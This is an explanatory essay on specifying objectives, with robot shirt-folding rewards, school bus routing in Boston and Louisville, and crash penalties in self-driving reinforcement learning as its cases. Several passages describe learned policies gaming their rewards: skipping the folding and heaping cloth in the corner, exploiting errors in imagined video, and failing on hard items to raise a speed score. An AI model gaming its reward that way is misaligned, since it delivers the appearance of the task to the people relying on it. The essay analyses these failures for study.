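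Throughput combines speed and reliability, so the owner of the laundry may prefer a robot with lower throughput. A robot that makes 20 attempts an hour and succeeds in 95% of them folds 19 shirts and fails on one. A robot that makes 25 attempts an hour and succeeds in 80% of them folds 20 shirts and fails on five. The second robot has higher throughput, but it leaves someone five shirts to refold each hour instead of one.

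### The direction of the collar

The definitions for T-shirts and button-up shirts do not mention which way the collar should face. The model trained to imitate demonstrations sometimes left it facing down, and Amin and colleagues used this fault to test whether reinforcement learning could remove a specific unwanted behaviour. They laid the orange T-shirt flat in a position from which the model often failed, and counted a fold as successful only if the collar was centred and facing up. After two rounds of 600 attempts each, the robot succeeded 97% of the time. In the main text, they attribute this to reinforcement learning without human corrections, but their appendix lists 658 attempts with corrections for the same experiment, so it is uncertain how much of the result came from the success label alone.

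People who ask for a folded shirt rarely mention the collar, probably because they have never had to. The requirement that the collar not end up underneath became explicit only after a robot had violated it. Read literally, the 200-second definition for T-shirts accepts a shirt with its collar underneath, and training on that definition would make the robot faster at folding shirts that way. A rater might have rejected these shirts anyway for poor quality, in which case the definition applied in practice was stricter than the written one.

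Adding the requirement was then simple. The raters only had to apply one more condition, and the reward formula stayed the same, whereas the geometric tests would have needed a new point on the garment and a new threshold. But the experiment offers no way to find other unstated requirements, such as keeping the print on a shirt visible or fastening the top button, before a robot violates them.

### Penalties for the way a robot folds

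Human judges can also watch the whole attempt. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ALOE*, a training method published three months after π∗0.6, used the same three-part reward on a different two-armed robot, and set C to the average length of an attempt at the task. An attempt succeeds if the clothes are "neatly folded". It fails, and costs C, if the robot does any of the following:

- closes its gripper on nothing, or on several layers of cloth
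- shakes the garment repeatedly
- starts folding before it has flattened the garment
- flattens the garment again during folding
- hits the table
- exceeds 10,000 steps, or about five and a half minutes

ALOE's reward penalizes shaking a shirt as much as not folding it at all, so an attempt that ends with a perfectly folded shirt can still count as a failure. Under Physical Intelligence's written definitions, the only penalty for shaking a shirt is the time it takes.

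Judging the method has advantages. A collision can damage the robot or the table without leaving a trace on the shirt. A penalty given when the robot starts folding a crumpled shirt identifies the mistake, while a failure label several minutes later does not. But most items on the list are proxies for a good result, and they can be wrong. People shake out laundry to remove creases, and it is sensible to smooth a shirt again when a fold slips. Yang and colleagues tested robustness by disturbing the garment during folding, and counted the attempt as a success if the robot adjusted and finished, which it did 92.3% of the time. A robot that recovered by flattening the shirt again would have passed this test by doing something that the reward lists as a failure.

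ALOE reached a 58.7% success rate on laundry, compared with 15% for the imitation policy it started from and 52.2% for a rival training method. These rates use the reward's own criteria, so they can't be compared directly with the more than 90% that Physical Intelligence's robot achieved on T-shirts and shorts. The robots, the garments and the definition of failure all differed. *ViVa* (Lv, Li and colleagues, 2026) used another definition, under which a shirt has to be neatly folded and back in its basket within 300 seconds, so a shirt stacked in the corner of the table would fail even though it passes Physical Intelligence's T-shirt test.

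### Measuring progress through a fold

Another way to give the robot feedback before an attempt ends is to train a reward model that estimates how much of the task is done, from 0 at the start to 1 at the end. The model needs labeled examples, and the easiest way to label them is by elapsed time. If a successful demonstration lasts 100 seconds, the image at 30 seconds gets the label 0.3.

Chen, Yu and colleagues (2025) found in *SARM* that labelling progress by the fraction of time elapsed works badly for T-shirts, because the time needed to flatten them varies widely. Suppose one person flattens a shirt in 10 seconds and folds it in 40. The flat shirt appears a fifth of the way through, so its label is 0.2. If another person takes 160 seconds to flatten the shirt and 40 to fold it, the flat shirt is labelled 0.8, although the remaining work is the same. Chen and colleagues report exactly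 this range, from 0.2 to 0.8, for identical states of the task, so a network trained on such labels receives contradictory answers for the same picture.

Their reward model, SARM, replaces the clock with stages:

1. The researchers divide the task into stages. In the simpler of their two schemes these are grabbing the shirt, moving it to the centre, flattening it, folding it and putting it in the corner.
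2. Annotators watch each demonstration and mark where every stage starts and ends. The researchers discard demonstrations that lack a stage, and exclude those with serious mistakes.
3. For each stage k, the researchers compute ᾱₖ, the average share of a demonstration's time that the stage takes up. The shares are 5%, 5%, 25%, 55% and 10%.
4. Each image then receives a progress label, y, from the formula

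y = (ᾱ₁ + … + ᾱₖ₋₁) + ᾱₖ τ

Here k is the current stage and τ is the fraction of that stage's time that has passed. A shirt that has just become flat gets the label 0.05 + 0.05 + 0.25 = 0.35, however long the flattening took. Halfway through folding, the label is 0.35 + 0.55 × 0.5 = 0.625.

5. One network learns to predict the stage from recent camera images and the positions of the robot's joints, and another uses that prediction to estimate the progress within the stage.

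The progress labels still depend partly on time. Folding accounts for 55% of progress because people spend 55% of their time on it, which may not match its importance to a tidy result. Within a stage, the label rises steadily even while the demonstrator fumbles. The stages also favour one way of folding. The more detailed scheme requires a near-side fold, a far-side fold, a quarter turn and two more folds, so a demonstration that produced an equally neat shirt another way would be excluded from the training set.

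Lv and colleagues' later system still uses elapsed time. Its predictor learns the fraction of an attempt's duration that remains, plus a penalty of 1 if the attempt failed. A flat shirt therefore has a different target in a slow attempt than in a quick one. A successful attempt also has a total time penalty of about 1 whether it takes 100 seconds or 290, whereas the π∗0.6 reward is higher for the faster attempt.

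Chen and colleagues used SARM to decide which parts of 200 hours of demonstrations a robot should imitate. They compared the predicted progress at each moment with the prediction 25 actions later, a little under a second. A rise of more than 0.01, a pace that would finish a shirt in about a minute and a half, received full weight. Smaller rises received partial weight, and moments when progress fell received none. The final test required a neatly folded shirt in the corner of the table, within three minutes from a flat start and five minutes from a crumpled one. Each policy made 12 attempts from each start:

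| How the robot learned from the demonstrations | Flat start | Crumpled start |
|---|---|---|
| Plain imitation of all 200 hours | 1 (8%) | 0 (0%) |
| Plain imitation of the 20 hours of demonstrations that took under two minutes | 7 (58%) | 0 (0%) |
| Weighted by ReWiND, an earlier reward model that uses elapsed time | 6 (50%) | 3 (25%) |
| Weighted by SARM | 10 (83%) | 8 (67%) |

With 12 attempts per cell, the difference between 10 and 7 successes could easily be chance. The difference between 8 and none from a crumpled start is much stronger evidence. Keeping only the quick demonstrations treats speed as a proxy for skill, which seems adequate once the shirt is flat. It fails for crumpled shirts, where the robot also has to judge whether the shirt is flat enough to fold. Lv and colleagues also found most robot errors at this stage, with failed or poor spreading making up 72.8% of the errors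 they annotated in shirt folding.

### Reward for a failed fold

Reward models can overestimate or underestimate a robot's progress. Chen and colleagues collected 12 successful, 12 partly successful and 12 failed attempts by real robots, then used the predictions of several reward models to sort them into these groups. SARM sorted 35 of the 36 correctly. VLC greatly overestimated progress, classifying all 12 successes correctly but all 24 other attempts wrongly. VICtoR underestimated it, classifying all 12 failures correctly but none of the successes. GVL also missed every success.

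Using an optimistic model as the reward is dangerous because the robot can score highly without finishing the task. In one attempt, a robot had almost folded the shirt when it crumpled the cloth and put the heap in the corner. ReWiND still predicted high progress, presumably because the corner is where finished shirts go. A robot trained to maximise that prediction could learn to skip the folding. A pessimistic model scores a good fold only slightly higher than a bad one, which gives the robot little incentive to fold well.

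The model overestimates progress partly because of its training data. People who demonstrate a fold rarely undo it, so a model trained only on demonstrations can learn that progress always rises. Chen and colleagues, following ReWiND, added reversed frames to the end of some training clips to imitate a fold coming undone. Without this step, SARM correctly classified only 9 of the 12 failed robot attempts instead of all 12. Its accuracy on human demonstrations hardly changed, so a test on demonstrations alone would have missed the fault.

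*RARM* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a reward model designed to withhold reward when it is uncertain. The model compares the robot's last few frames with short clips from a single successful demonstration and finds the best match. If the match is close enough and lies further along the demonstration than any earlier match, the robot receives a reward of 1. Otherwise it receives 0, so it cannot earn reward by repeating a stage. How close the match must be depends on how well the demonstration matches itself at that clip.

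In a comparison of one successful and one failed cloth-folding attempt, RARM gave the failed attempt 0.50 times as much reward as the successful one. With four other models, scored by the same rule but without RARM's confidence check, this ratio was between 0.82 and 0.97. Removing the check from RARM raised its ratio to 1.89, so the failure earned nearly twice as much as the success. This is only one pair of attempts, and half the reward is still a lot for a failed fold.

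RARM nevertheless helped a real robot learn. The task was to fold one side of a shirt over, rotate the shirt by 45 degrees and fold the other side over. Before reinforcement learning, the robot succeeded in 2 of 30 test attempts. After 90 training attempts, it succeeded in 25 of 30 with RARM, 9 of 30 with a rival progress model and 7 of 30 with only a success label. Complete folds were rare during training, so the robot learned little from the success label, while RARM rewarded even the first fold. After 30 training attempts, however, it succeeded in 4 of 30 with either progress model. The success test required the three stages in order, and Yang's group acknowledges that one demonstration may not cover other valid ways of doing a task.

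Zhang, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *RoboStep*, argue that models trained on images and text should not estimate overall progress. In their system, one model splits a task into steps and writes a small reward function for each. A second model uses camera images to classify the current step as complete or incomplete. When it classifies the step as complete, the robot receives a bonus and the system switches to the next step's reward function. Across 75 simulated tasks, the system averaged a success rate of 49.0%, compared with 4.4% to 11.8% for five models that predict progress.

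On cloth and other deformable objects, RoboStep had no advantage over a simple reward for success at the end of the task. It succeeded 31.5% of the time, compared with 35.2% for the simple reward. Replacing its visual check with rules based on the simulator's exact measurements lowered the rate to 27.0%. Zhang and colleagues note that completed folds are hard to define by particle positions, the same difficulty that the geometric tests ran into. Their benchmark has few deformable tasks, so these differences are weak evidence for any one method.

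Automatic judges can reduce the human work further if a robot practises in generated video. *ReCal-VLA* (Chang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses one model to predict what the camera would show after each action and another to label the imagined attempt a success or a failure. A policy trained only this way can exploit errors in the video and improve there without improving in reality. The method therefore adds real attempts and gives imagined ones less weight when the imagined ones predict real outcomes poorly. On real cloth folding, the policy succeeded 84% of the time, within two percentage points of a policy trained only on real attempts, and used 72% fewer real attempts.

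### Different homes, different ideas of tidy

All these systems train towards one standard of success, although people disagree about what counts as tidy. *In-situ Value-aligned Human-Robot Interactions with Physical Constraints* (2025) covers four kinds of chore in which people's preferences typically differ: tidying up, cleaning, packing and loading. Its default preference for tidying a table is to lay everything flat rather than stack it. Physical Intelligence's robot has to stack its T-shirts to succeed, so a household that preferred things laid flat would be dissatisfied even when the robot met its standard.

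Where the shirts should go depends on considerations that can conflict. *Explaining Why Things Go Where They Go* (Meng and Carreno-Medrano, 2025) distinguishes four: whether an item fits the space, whether people can easily reach it, whether it belongs with the things around it, and whether it is where most people would expect it. A school shirt on a chair by the door is easy to reach in the morning, but most people would look for it in a wardrobe. Meng and Carreno-Medrano developed a questionnaire to measure how much each consideration matters to a person and tested it with 63 participants. A planning program that used the participants' preferences produced arrangements close to the participants' own.

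Robots can also infer such preferences from examples. In 2023 the robot TidyBot used a language model to turn a few examples of where a person puts things into a general rule, such as light clothes in the drawer and dark ones in the closet. *Personalized Robotic Object Rearrangement from Scene Context* (2025) introduces PARSEC, a benchmark in which a robot has to work out a person's system from earlier arrangements and the objects already on the shelves. The aim is to spare the person from giving detailed instructions for every new object or home. *EgoAsk* (2026) adds that a robot may need to know who owns an object and what it means to them. A worn-out T-shirt, for example, may be a cleaning rag in one home and a keepsake in another.

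A robot doesn't need a personal rule for every object. *When to Personalize Household Object Search* (2026) examined guesses about where 15 easily misplaced items would be. In blind comparisons, people preferred guesses tailored to the resident mainly when the object had no fixed place. For objects that nearly everyone keeps in the same place, guesses based on the general population still did well. The study concerns finding things rather than putting them away, but it suggests that a robot could start with common habits and ask only about objects whose place varies from home to home.

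Folding preferences may take more training to accommodate than storage preferences. A robot can learn which drawer to use from a few examples, because it can already open a drawer and put a shirt inside. A different fold may require new movements. Physical Intelligence's collar experiment took 1,200 attempts of up to 200 seconds each, or as much as 67 hours of robot time, to change one detail of one T-shirt's fold.

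## Getting children to school: bus plans in Boston and Louisville

School districts in Boston and Louisville used software to plan children's travel to school, and both plans failed some families. Neither case involved reinforcement learning, and AlphaRoute, the company that supplied Louisville's routing software, denied using AI there. But people still had to decide what should count against a plan, and their decisions affected tens of thousands of children.

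### Fewer buses for the same ride

In 2017 Boston spent over a tenth of its $1 billion school budget on transport, and its staff still worked out bus routes by hand. A team from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) won a competition to do it by computer. Bertsimas, Delarue and Martin (2019), in *From School Buses to Start Times*, describe the team's algorithm, which works in four steps:

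1. **Stops.** Each pupil has a list of allowed stops. For each school, the program chooses the stops that minimise

   number of stops + λ × total walking distance.

A large λ assigns every child to the nearest allowed stop, while a small one makes children walk further so that the bus can stop less often. A pupil with special needs may have only one allowed stop, at their front door.

2. **Trips.** The program generates many trips that respect the bus's capacity and a maximum ride time. It then picks a set that covers every stop and minimises a weighted sum of the number of trips and the total time pupils spend on board. Different weights produce several alternative sets for each school, some with more buses and shorter rides.

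3. **Selection.** It picks one alternative for each school so that the whole district needs as few buses as possible.

4. **Schedules.** It assigns the trips to buses. Since schools start at different times, one bus can serve several schools in a morning.

The selection step matters because the trips that are best for one school alone may keep its buses too long to reach the next school. In simulated districts, having two options per school instead of one reduced the number of buses by 20%.

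The program treats travel times as fixed and known, so the buses in every plan it produces are scheduled to arrive on time. To allow for traffic, the researchers had buses reach some schools 10 or 15 minutes before classes start, although unloading may take only three. This buffer also keeps a delay on one trip from spreading to the next, but it uses time in which the bus could be carrying other children. Even with the buffer, Bertsimas and colleagues consider it practically impossible for buses always to be on time.

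The program found a plan that used 530 buses, compared with 650 in the manual one. Boston chose to remove only 50 in the first year, which saved almost $5 million, and the average ride stayed at about 23 minutes. Some children may still have had longer rides, offset in the average by shorter rides for others.

### Start times as a weighted sum

Further savings depended on when schools started. Most Boston schools began at about 7:30, 8:30 or 9:30, so that a bus could serve up to three of them. The MIT team wanted to choose new times for all 125 public schools, but it could not plan a full set of routes for every possible timetable. It therefore used a proxy for transport costs. For any two trips, let Δt be the time between the end of the first and the start of the second. If one bus can do both, the pair contributes

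c = −(T̄ − Δt) / T̄ when Δt is less than T̄, and 0 otherwise.

T̄ is the longest gap that still counts as a good connection. If T̄ is 30 minutes, a gap of 6 minutes contributes −0.8 and a gap of 24 minutes contributes −0.2. These terms add up to a lower, and therefore better, score for timetables in which buses spend little time idle or empty.

When the researchers minimised this proxy alone, too few schools ended up with early or late start times, and the district needed more buses. They corrected this by adding a second term that rewards spreading out the start times. They could detect the fault by running the full routing program and counting the buses, but they had no comparable way to measure the effects on families.

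The district tried to measure what people wanted by asking parents and staff to rate start times between 7:00 and 9:30 on a scale from 1 to 7. The researchers rescaled each person's ratings so that the favourite time scored 1 and the least favourite 0, and gave parents twice the weight of staff. Rescaling removes differences in how people use the scale, but it also removes differences in how much they care. Suppose one parent rates 8:30 at 7 and 7:15 at 6, while another rates them 7 and 1 because she would lose her job if school started at 7:15. If these are their highest and lowest ratings, both parents' scores become 1 for 8:30 and 0 for 7:15.

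Boston moved away from this score because every start time had supporters and critics at every school. Small improvements were also expensive, sometimes requiring dozens of extra buses. Schools with more disadvantaged pupils had lower response rates, so the survey represented those families less well.

A public consultation then produced four broader goals, which the district wanted to pursue equitably:

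- more high-school pupils starting after 8:00
- fewer elementary pupils finishing after 4:00
- better times for schools with many special-education pupils
- transport savings that could go back into classrooms

In the researchers' model, each goal becomes a cost, C, for a complete timetable, and the district sets its weight, η:

total cost = η₁C₁ + η₂C₂ + η₃C₃ + …

Bertsimas, Delarue and colleagues (2020) explored tens of thousands of trade-offs. The plan that Boston chose would have reduced the share of high-school pupils starting before 8:00 a.m. from 74% to 6%, and the share of elementary pupils finishing after 4:00 p.m. from 33% to 15%. *Bus Routing Optimization Helps Boston Public Schools Design Better Policies* estimates that the plan would have saved a further $12 million a year.

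Both goals have a sharp threshold, like the 8:30 rule for the school car. The American Academy of Pediatrics recommends that teenagers start school no earlier than 8:30, but an 8:05 start satisfies Boston's goal. The elementary school goal limits how late children finish but not how early, so a 1:15 dismissal meets it as fully as a 3:30 one, even for a child with nobody at home at 1:15.

### The families who lost by the plan

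The Boston School Committee approved the change unanimously on 6 December 2017. Many families objected when they saw the new times. Bertsimas and Delarue's 2020 paper, written with district staff, reports that 85% of schools would have changed their start time, by a median of one hour. *5 questions about Boston's plan to change school start times, answered* (2017) cites a city councillor's office, which counted 17 elementary schools with changes of two hours or more. The Regulatory Review's *Smart Algorithmic Change Requires a Collaborative Political Process* (2019) describes start times that would have moved from 9:30 to 7:15, and families with children of different ages who would have had to manage up to three bus schedules.

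Boston officials said that to let teenagers start school later while keeping transport costs down, they had to move elementary classes earlier, according to GBH's *Boston Public Schools Reverses Decision to Change Start Times* (2017). Some children would have finished at 1:15, and their parents would have needed more after-school care. At one elementary school, this care already cost $325 a month per child. For two children that is $650, almost a third of the $2,100 monthly income the article gives for a poor family of four. The district's budget would have included the savings on buses but not what these families paid for care.

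The objective could have included such losses. In their technical appendix, Bertsimas and colleagues list a penalty for moving a school from its current time, and another for conflicts with after-school programmes, among the options they explored with the district. Neither is one of the four goals, and the researchers do not report a weight for either in the chosen plan. If the plan included a penalty for change, it was too low to prevent shifts of more than two hours.

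The form of that penalty would have mattered as well as its weight. If the penalty is proportional to the change, moving two schools' start times by one hour each is as bad as moving one school's by two hours. If it grows with the square of the change, the two-hour move is twice as bad, because 2² = 4 while 1² + 1² = 2. The appendix allows either form, so someone has to decide how much worse a large disruption is than several small ones.

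Families and officials also disagreed about whether the plan was fair. The district's equity analysis found that the changes did not correlate with race or socioeconomic status. The Boston branch of the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, and other groups replied that parents of colour more often have low-wage jobs with little flexibility, and would find it harder to arrange their lives around a school day that ended at 1:15 or 1:55. Both claims can be true, because two groups can face the same average change in minutes while one has far more trouble coping with it.

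On 22 December the superintendent, Tommy Chang, withdrew the new times. The Dorchester Reporter's *BPS will not implement new bell times after community rebuke* reprints his letter, in which he concedes "a more significant disruption to family schedules than we intended". He promised to work on a new schedule for later years. The district never carried out the 2017 plan, but it kept the routing algorithm.

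The old timetable was unfair too. Elementary pupils started later in wealthier neighbourhoods, and disadvantaged high-school pupils were more likely than others to start before 7:30. The Boston Teachers Union welcomed the withdrawal but warned that it would be hard on schools that ran from 9:30 until after 4:10, and on families who had looked forward to later high-school starts. A penalty for changing start times protects people who have organised their lives around the current schedule, even if that schedule is unfair to others.

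### What the researchers learned from Boston

In their 2019 account, Bertsimas and colleagues treat the protest mainly as a source of objectives missing from the model. They argue that the model could include the families' concerns and that the district could adjust the weights. They hoped an algorithm would let officials decide by a standard the community had agreed on instead of giving in to special interests.

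Arthur Delarue later put more emphasis on how people use the software. He told UVA Darden, the business school where he now teaches, that a schedule has to keep bus costs under control, but that it matters more that people who know the district can "explore what's possible and what they want." He had tried this in San Francisco with Sébastien Martin, another member of the Boston team, and Zhen Lian. Their simpler estimate of transport costs let them produce a schedule in tens of seconds, compared with 30 minutes in Boston. Officials could tick constraints in a spreadsheet, see the schedules and try again. An official who noticed that a school would finish far too early could rule that out before anyone voted on the plan.

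San Francisco changed the start times of all 133 schools in 2021 and saved more than $5 million a year. The team's paper, *Algorithmic Precision and Human Decision*, calls this the first optimisation-driven change of school start times in the United States. It attributes earlier failures to policy problems that arose despite advanced optimisation.

The comparison with Boston doesn't isolate the effect of the spreadsheet. A new state law required later starts, and pupils were returning from online classes, so families had less of a routine to disrupt. In a survey the following year, families rated the new times 3.26 out of 5 on average, a little above neutral. *Surprise?* (2023), a student research poster on the survey, also reports lower averages of 2.98 among African American families and 2.90 among American Indian and Alaskan Native families. A district that looked only at the overall average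 would miss that these groups were slightly dissatisfied.

### Louisville's first day of school

On 9 August 2023, Jefferson County Public Schools, which serves Louisville, Kentucky, began the school year with a new transport plan. The district had to carry more than 60,000 pupils with just over 600 drivers. The last child got home just before 10 p.m. The superintendent, Marty Pollio, apologised and called the day a transportation disaster. The district then commissioned an outside review, and the consultants conducted 101 interviews and watched buses at 32 schools.

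Prismatic Services' *An Assessment of the Transportation Program and the Transportation Activities* identifies three changes that the district introduced on the same day:

- **School choice:** pupils in West Louisville who previously had to attend a distant school could now choose one closer to home.
- **Start times:** the district moved them partly because of research on sleep and partly because it was short of drivers.
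- **Routing:** new software was supposed to make routes more efficient, so that the district would need fewer drivers.

The first two changes depended on the third. More choice meant more combinations of homes and schools to connect, and the new timetable worked only if drivers finished one run in time to begin the next. Prismatic therefore warns against looking at any one change without the other two.

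The driver shortage was real, and by August 2021 the district had already cut about 200 routes over six or seven years. But the routing goal carried a risk, because a plan that uses as few drivers as possible leaves little spare time between runs. Suppose a driver has three afternoon runs with 10 minutes between them, and each run takes 40 minutes longer than planned. The first group of children gets home 40 minutes late, the second 70 minutes late and the third 100 minutes late. With more drivers, the same error in travel times would cause less delay on the later runs.

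Other faults had little to do with the objective. For example, the district lacked data on some of the problems it was causing. Staff told Prismatic that some parents changed their child's school because no bus was available, and that the district did not record most of these cases. One employee had a list of 57. Some families eventually got a bus, while others settled for a school that wasn't their first choice. If the district judged its buses by the average delay of the children on board, losing these pupils could improve the average, much as a folding robot can raise its speed score by failing on the shirts that take longest to fold.

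The timing made errors more harmful. In March 2022 the district planned to start with a small number of schools that August, but that spring it decided instead to launch all three changes together in 2023. A trial at a few schools might have shown that runs took longer than planned while there were still enough drivers to help.

There were also management failures. In November 2020 a state audit recommended that the district include its transport department in discussions about school choice and recruit enough drivers to support it. A presentation on the audit to the school board a month later gave no details on either recommendation. One person told Prismatic that everyone on the school side knew the choice plan would be "a heavy lift for transportation," knowledge that a better cost function would not have brought to the board.

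Some faults are harder to classify. Prismatic Services' report has appendices on unsafe stops and lengthy routes in the AlphaRoute plan. A stop on a dangerous road is a fault in the objective if no rule forbids such stops, in the data if there is a rule but the map doesn't mark the road as dangerous, and in management if a driver reports the stop and nobody moves it.

### Average delay, longest delay and fairness

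How bad a day like Louisville's looks depends on how the district summarises the delays. Suppose two plans each carry 1,000 children:

| Plan | Average delay | Longest delay | Children on time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: every child is 9 minutes late | 9 minutes | 9 minutes | 0% |
| B: 950 children are on time and 50 are three hours late | 9 minutes | 180 minutes | 95% |

The averages are equal, because 50 × 180 / 1,000 = 9. If the district measures the share of children who arrive on time, it will choose plan B, although most parents would surely prefer plan A. Minimising the longest delay selects plan A, but it would also select plan A over a plan in which one child is 10 minutes late and the other 999 are on time.

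Minimising the longest delay also ignores all the shorter ones. If one child in 1,000 has to be 9 minutes late, the rule gives the same score to a plan in which the other 999 are on time and a plan in which they are all 9 minutes late too. A refinement called lexicographic minimax breaks such ties by minimising the longest delay, then the second longest, and so on. In this example, it selects the plan with only one late child.

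Banerjee and Smilowitz (2018), in *Incorporating Equity into the School Bus Scheduling Problem*, compared these approaches for the problem that defeated Boston's plan, changes in start times. They created ten random versions of a real district with 15 schools and measured how far each school's start time moved. In one scenario, a third of the schools started at 8:15, a third at 8:45 and a third at 9:20. With the smallest possible number of buses, the results were:

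| What the program minimised after the number of buses | Average change (minutes) | Standard deviation (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 29.67 | 22.54 |
| Largest change | 22.57 | 18.31 |
| Largest change, then second largest, and so on | 19.17 | 17.28 |
| Total change | 16.90 | 18.74 |

The standard deviation measures how unevenly the changes fall on different schools. Minimising the total change gives the smallest average but spreads the changes less evenly than the lexicographic method, whose average is a little over two minutes higher. The first row shows how much the other objectives can achieve without extra buses. Many timetables need the same minimum number of buses, and a program that minimises only the number of buses may pick one that moves school times much further than necessary.

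Greater fairness can require more buses. Banerjee and Smilowitz define the price of fairness as the extra buses a fair plan needs, divided by the number in the cheapest plan. If the cheapest plan needs 24 buses and a fair one needs 27, the price of fairness is 3/24, or 12.5%. This price depends heavily on the existing timetable. In a hypothetical district where all schools started at 8:45, a plan could save over $750,000 a year without moving any school's start time by more than 15 minutes. The real district already had staggered start times, and the researchers could not find a sufficiently fair schedule that saved at least $500,000, which the district required before it would change any times.

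These comparisons measure disruption in minutes per school. Banerjee and Smilowitz's model lets a district weight disruption differently for each school. Those weights could reflect the NAACP's objection in Boston, but the district would have to estimate how much harder an early finish is for one community than for another.

Fairness between groups is another separate requirement. Bertsimas and colleagues show how to penalise the squared difference between the average costs of two groups of schools. Suppose the 1,000 children in plan B come from ten neighbourhoods of 100 each. If all 50 late children live in one neighbourhood, its average delay is 90 minutes and the other neighbourhoods' is zero, so the penalty is large. If five live in each neighbourhood, every average is 9 minutes and the penalty disappears, even though 50 children still get home three hours late.

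### What parents mean by a safe arrival

Parents who ask a school district to get their child home safely usually expect a safe stop, a bearable ride, and a way to find out where the child is. The Boston model partly represents the first two and leaves out the third.

The program can assign pupils only to stops on their allowed lists, and the district can exclude stops that require a child to cross a major road. The quality of these lists depends on how well the district knows its streets. The lists also don't change with the time of day, though a stop that is safe at 3:00 may be unsafe at 4:45 in December. Boston parents had complained that late finishes made young children walk home in the dark. Other drivers also affect safety, including robotaxis, which have illegally passed stopped school buses.

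The model sets a maximum ride time, which was 45 or 90 minutes in the researchers' benchmark tests, and adds a penalty for each minute a child rides. Below the maximum, the program balances the children's total ride time against the number of trips. One extra minute for each of 60 children adds the same penalty as an extra hour for one child. A minute also counts the same for a teenager listening to music as for a five-year-old who needs the toilet.

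Neither the routing objective nor the start-time objective includes whether parents know where the bus is. An hour's delay is the same whether parents can follow the bus on a phone or have heard nothing since the school closed. Changing the weights would not help, because the program chooses stops, trips and times, and parents can't learn where a bus is from any of these. To keep parents informed, the district would need a way to track its buses and enough staff to answer the phones, and on a day like 9 August it would need both until the last child was home.

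## Safe driving as a weighted sum

A routing program weighs its goals once, when it draws up the plan. A self-driving car has to weigh progress against caution many times a second. Researchers who train one by reinforcement learning usually express the choice as a weighted sum:

reward for a step = w₁ × progress − w₂ × collision − w₃ × discomfort − …

A crash should outweigh a little progress, and the designer has to specify by how much. In 2021, Knox and colleagues worked out the implications of the weights that researchers had chosen.

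### A crash halfway or a parked car

Knox and colleagues collected 19 papers on reinforcement learning for driving, including every one they could find at the leading robotics and machine-learning venues, and examined ten in detail. Nine of the ten left out part of the problem specification, such as the discount factor or the rule for ending an attempt, so Knox and colleagues had to ask the authors.

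Thirteen of the 19 papers used reward shaping, mostly for habits that tend to go with good driving. Some penalised distance from the centre of the lane, one rewarded overtaking, and one penalised having the turn signal on. Such habits are sometimes wrong. A penalty for changing lanes, for example, penalises a car for moving away from an erratic pedestrian. Eight of the ten papers examined in detail used shaping, and none of the eight separated it from the true reward.

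The reviewers then compared a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with one that never leaves its parking space. Almost anyone would prefer the car to stay parked. Nine of the ten reward functions allowed the comparison (cars could not collide in the tenth paper's simulation), and seven of those nine gave the crash a higher return. One of the seven was for a racing video game, where that hardly matters, but the other six were for ordinary driving.

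The table shows two reward functions that failed the test and the two that passed. The first two rows use CARLA, a widely used driving simulator.

| Task | Crash halfway | Parked | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 km trip in CARLA (2017) | 501 | 0 | 1,003 |
| 1 km trip in CARLA (2020) | 175 | −3,711 | 550 |
| Driving through a crowd (2019) | −2,342 | −120 | −31 |
| Crossing an intersection (2018) | −10.1 | −1 | 0.8 |

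In the first row, the car earns 1 point per metre, so it has collected 500 by the time it crashes. Damage runs from 0 to 1 with a weight of 0.00002, so a total wreck subtracts as many points as the car earns by moving 0.02 millimetres. In the second row, a parked car loses about 17 points a second for falling short of the desired speed, while a crash subtracts 50 points once, so standing still for three seconds loses about as many points as crashing.

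### How many kilometres per crash

A reward function can rank the three outcomes correctly and still allow far too much risk, as the school car's penalty of 1 for a crash did. Knox and colleagues measure the risk by comparing a parked car with a gamble, in which the car completes its trip with probability p and crashes halfway with probability 1 − p. At the indifference point, the two score the same:

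G(idle) = p G(success) + (1 − p) G(crash)

Solving for p gives

p = (G(idle) − G(crash)) / (G(success) − G(crash)).

Suppose a 10 km trip returns 100 if it succeeds and −1,000 if it ends in a crash, while staying parked returns 0. Driving and parking then score equally when the probability of success, p, is 1,000/1,100, or about 0.909, which is ten successful trips for every crash. The ten successful trips cover 100 km and the trip that crashes halfway covers 5 km, so the break-even rate is one collision per 105 km. A car that crashes less often than that scores higher by driving than by staying parked.

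For the crowd-driving reward in the table, p is 0.962 and the trip is 40 metres long, so the break-even point is one collision per 1.02 km. (The reviewers' appendix lists −516 for the crash, but their value of p follows from −2,342, which the paper's formula also gives.) The intersection reward breaks even at one collision per 0.11 km. None of the nine reward functions has a break-even point safer than the roughly one crash per 2,000 km that Knox and colleagues estimated for a legally drunk 16- to 17-year-old American driver.

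The short trips exaggerate the gap, because a car crossing an intersection covers only 20 metres, in the riskiest part of a drive. But even if each crossing counted as a 10 km trip, the intersection reward would break even at one crash per 56 km and the crowd reward at one per 256 km.

A designer can also start from an acceptable crash rate and work out the penalty. If the acceptable rate is one collision per 500,000 km, the car making 10 km trips needs 49,999.5 successful trips per crash, so the return for a crash has to be −100 × 49,999.5, or almost −5 million.

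The acceptable crash rate is also uncertain. *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) cites two figures for human drivers: one police-reported crash per 829,000 km across the United States, and one crash per 24,800 km in San Francisco. Matching the first requires a crash return of about −8.3 million, and matching the second about −248,000. The designer has to decide which drivers and streets to compare with, and whether an unreported scrape counts as a crash.

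Official statistics on self-driving cars have a similar weakness. California requires companies to report how often the safety driver takes over. A nervous safety driver who takes over early lowers the distance driven per takeover but may raise the distance driven per collision, so either figure alone is misleading.

### The case for a small penalty

Very large penalties make learning harder. With a crash return of −5 million, a policy early in training that crashes on half its trips averages about −2.5 million, while a parked car gets 0. Training may therefore teach the car not to move.

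Rare crashes also make the score extremely noisy, which makes it hard for the learner to judge small changes in its driving. A car at the break-even point crashes about once in 50,000 trips, so a sample of 1,000 trips has a 98% chance of containing no crash, in which case the average return is 100. One crash in the sample lowers the average to about −4,900.

Clipping, which limits every reward to a fixed range, can also greatly shrink a large penalty. Knox gives the example of a reward of 1 for arriving and −1,000,000 for a collision. If rewards are clipped to between −1 and 1, the crash penalty becomes −1, and a car that crashes on every second trip averages a reward of 0, the same as a parked car.

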